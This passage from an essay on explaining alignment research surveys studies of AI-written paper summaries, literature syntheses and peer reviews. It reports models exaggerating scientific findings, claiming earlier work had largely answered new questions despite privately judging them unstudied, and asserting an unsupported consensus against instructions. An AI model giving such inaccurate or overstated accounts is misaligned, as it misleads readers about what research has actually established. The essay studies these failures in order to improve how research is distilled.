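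Oderinwale also wants explanations to count in academic careers. The proposals are to give them permanent identifiers so that others can cite them, make them easier to find in academic search engines, and compare their citations only with those of similar work. Distill gave its articles identifiers, but its editors still lost faith in formal credit. The Alignment Journal is sceptical about badges from a new journal, and expects signed reviewer abstracts to do more than badges for reviewers' reputations.

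The most useful form of credit may be the original author's public approval. It assures readers that the explanation is faithful, and it protects the distiller from the suspicion of plagiarism that the biologist on the forum faced. To give it, the author has to read the explanation carefully once, which busy people often don't do.

### How well AI explains research papers

Readers can now ask AI to explain a research paper at almost no cost, as software users do with code. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that experts preferred literature summaries by OpenScholar, an AI system, to those by PhD students and postdocs, and that the AI summaries cost less than a penny each. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields favoured AI-simplified summaries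 for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. These readers judged which version seemed clearer, which is weaker evidence than a test of their understanding.

Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?*, tested something closer to distillation, with papers on the design of computer hardware:

1. Ten graduate students each had a week per paper to write an analysis of two papers, covering how the design works, why it works, its weaknesses and its hidden assumptions.
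2. Five AI reviewers with different specialities read each paper separately, and a final step combined their reports while keeping their disagreements.
3. Judges, mostly the same students, compared the two analyses of papers they had not worked on.

The judges preferred the AI analysis in 15 of 20 cases and the student's in four, with one tie. They knew which analysis was the AI's, and they did not have to read past the paper's abstract and introduction, so they could have missed technical errors. One judge did catch the AI confidently misreading a paper's main contribution, and clearly preferred the student's analysis despite giving the AI's a higher total score.

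Two of the other losses matter more for distillation. In both, the AI described the mechanism correctly but used undefined shorthand or gave only a general account, while the students explained it step by step. One judge wrote that reading the student's version was better than reading the paper. The AI did best at criticism, where it named specific missing tests. Aggarwal and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may well teach better.

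AI explanations also tend to overstate findings. Peters and Chin‐Yee, in a 2025 preprint, found that many widely used models overgeneralised scientific conclusions and that newer models tended to do worse. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, they collected 4,900 summaries, and six of the ten models systematically exaggerated. A typical change was from "was effective in this study" to "is effective". Asking the models for more accuracy made them exaggerate more often.

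Those models are now old, but the best current ones have a related problem. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gave six systems 40 research questions from newly accepted papers and kept those papers out of their searches. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and mostly suggested that earlier work had already done much of the work. When the six systems presented an earlier paper as a near match, they were wrong 34 times out of 43.

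This error is awkward for alignment. An AI that describes an experiment on one model as having mostly settled the question of when reward hacking happens would hide the gap that a reader on the forum wanted someone to fill.

Zyskind also found that the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims when they checked each cited paper separately. Assembling the answer from the yes-or-no judgment and these separate checks raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Asking a model to verify one claim at a time against the full text seems to achieve more than asking it to be careful. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers, so a better model alone may not fix the problem. AI models rather than researchers classified the answers, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution.

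Explaining how papers fit together is harder still. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools, Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, the full texts of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. A published review had already classified 18 of the articles as discussing the plume in substance and 84 as mentioning it in passing. All three tools recognised the 18, but they also treated between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. Codex and Claude Code quoted the articles word for word, so accurate quotation doesn't guarantee that a tool has understood what an article contributes.

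Two experts then rated the tools' syntheses without knowing which tool had written which. Both found them largely accurate, but one rated all three low for insight. The other, who had led the original review, gave the best one, Claude Code's, 4.2 out of 5 for insight. The instructions penalised unsupported statements and did not reward interpretation, which probably made the tools cautious. Even so, one synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden unsupported claims of consensus.

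One of the syntheses also described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. An expert caught the mistake because the field has an agreed definition. When researchers use a word like "goal" or "deception" in several senses, a model that repeats the most common one could spread a misreading that nobody can show is wrong.

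AI may be more dependable at criticizing explanations than at writing them. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave all 22,977 papers under full review an AI review, for less than $1 each. According to the Alignment Journal's post, survey respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, especially finding technical errors, but they were weak at judging novelty and significance. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught things that people would struggle to catch, and 49% said it had missed things that people would notice. A distiller could use an AI review to find technical mistakes in a draft before asking the author to read it.

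Alignment papers depend more than software on reasons that only their authors know, so AI will probably be less help in explaining them than in explaining `load_table`. It can define a paper's terms, fill in a skipped step of algebra or explain what an experiment measured. It can't report why Wentworth found a result interesting if he has never written that down.
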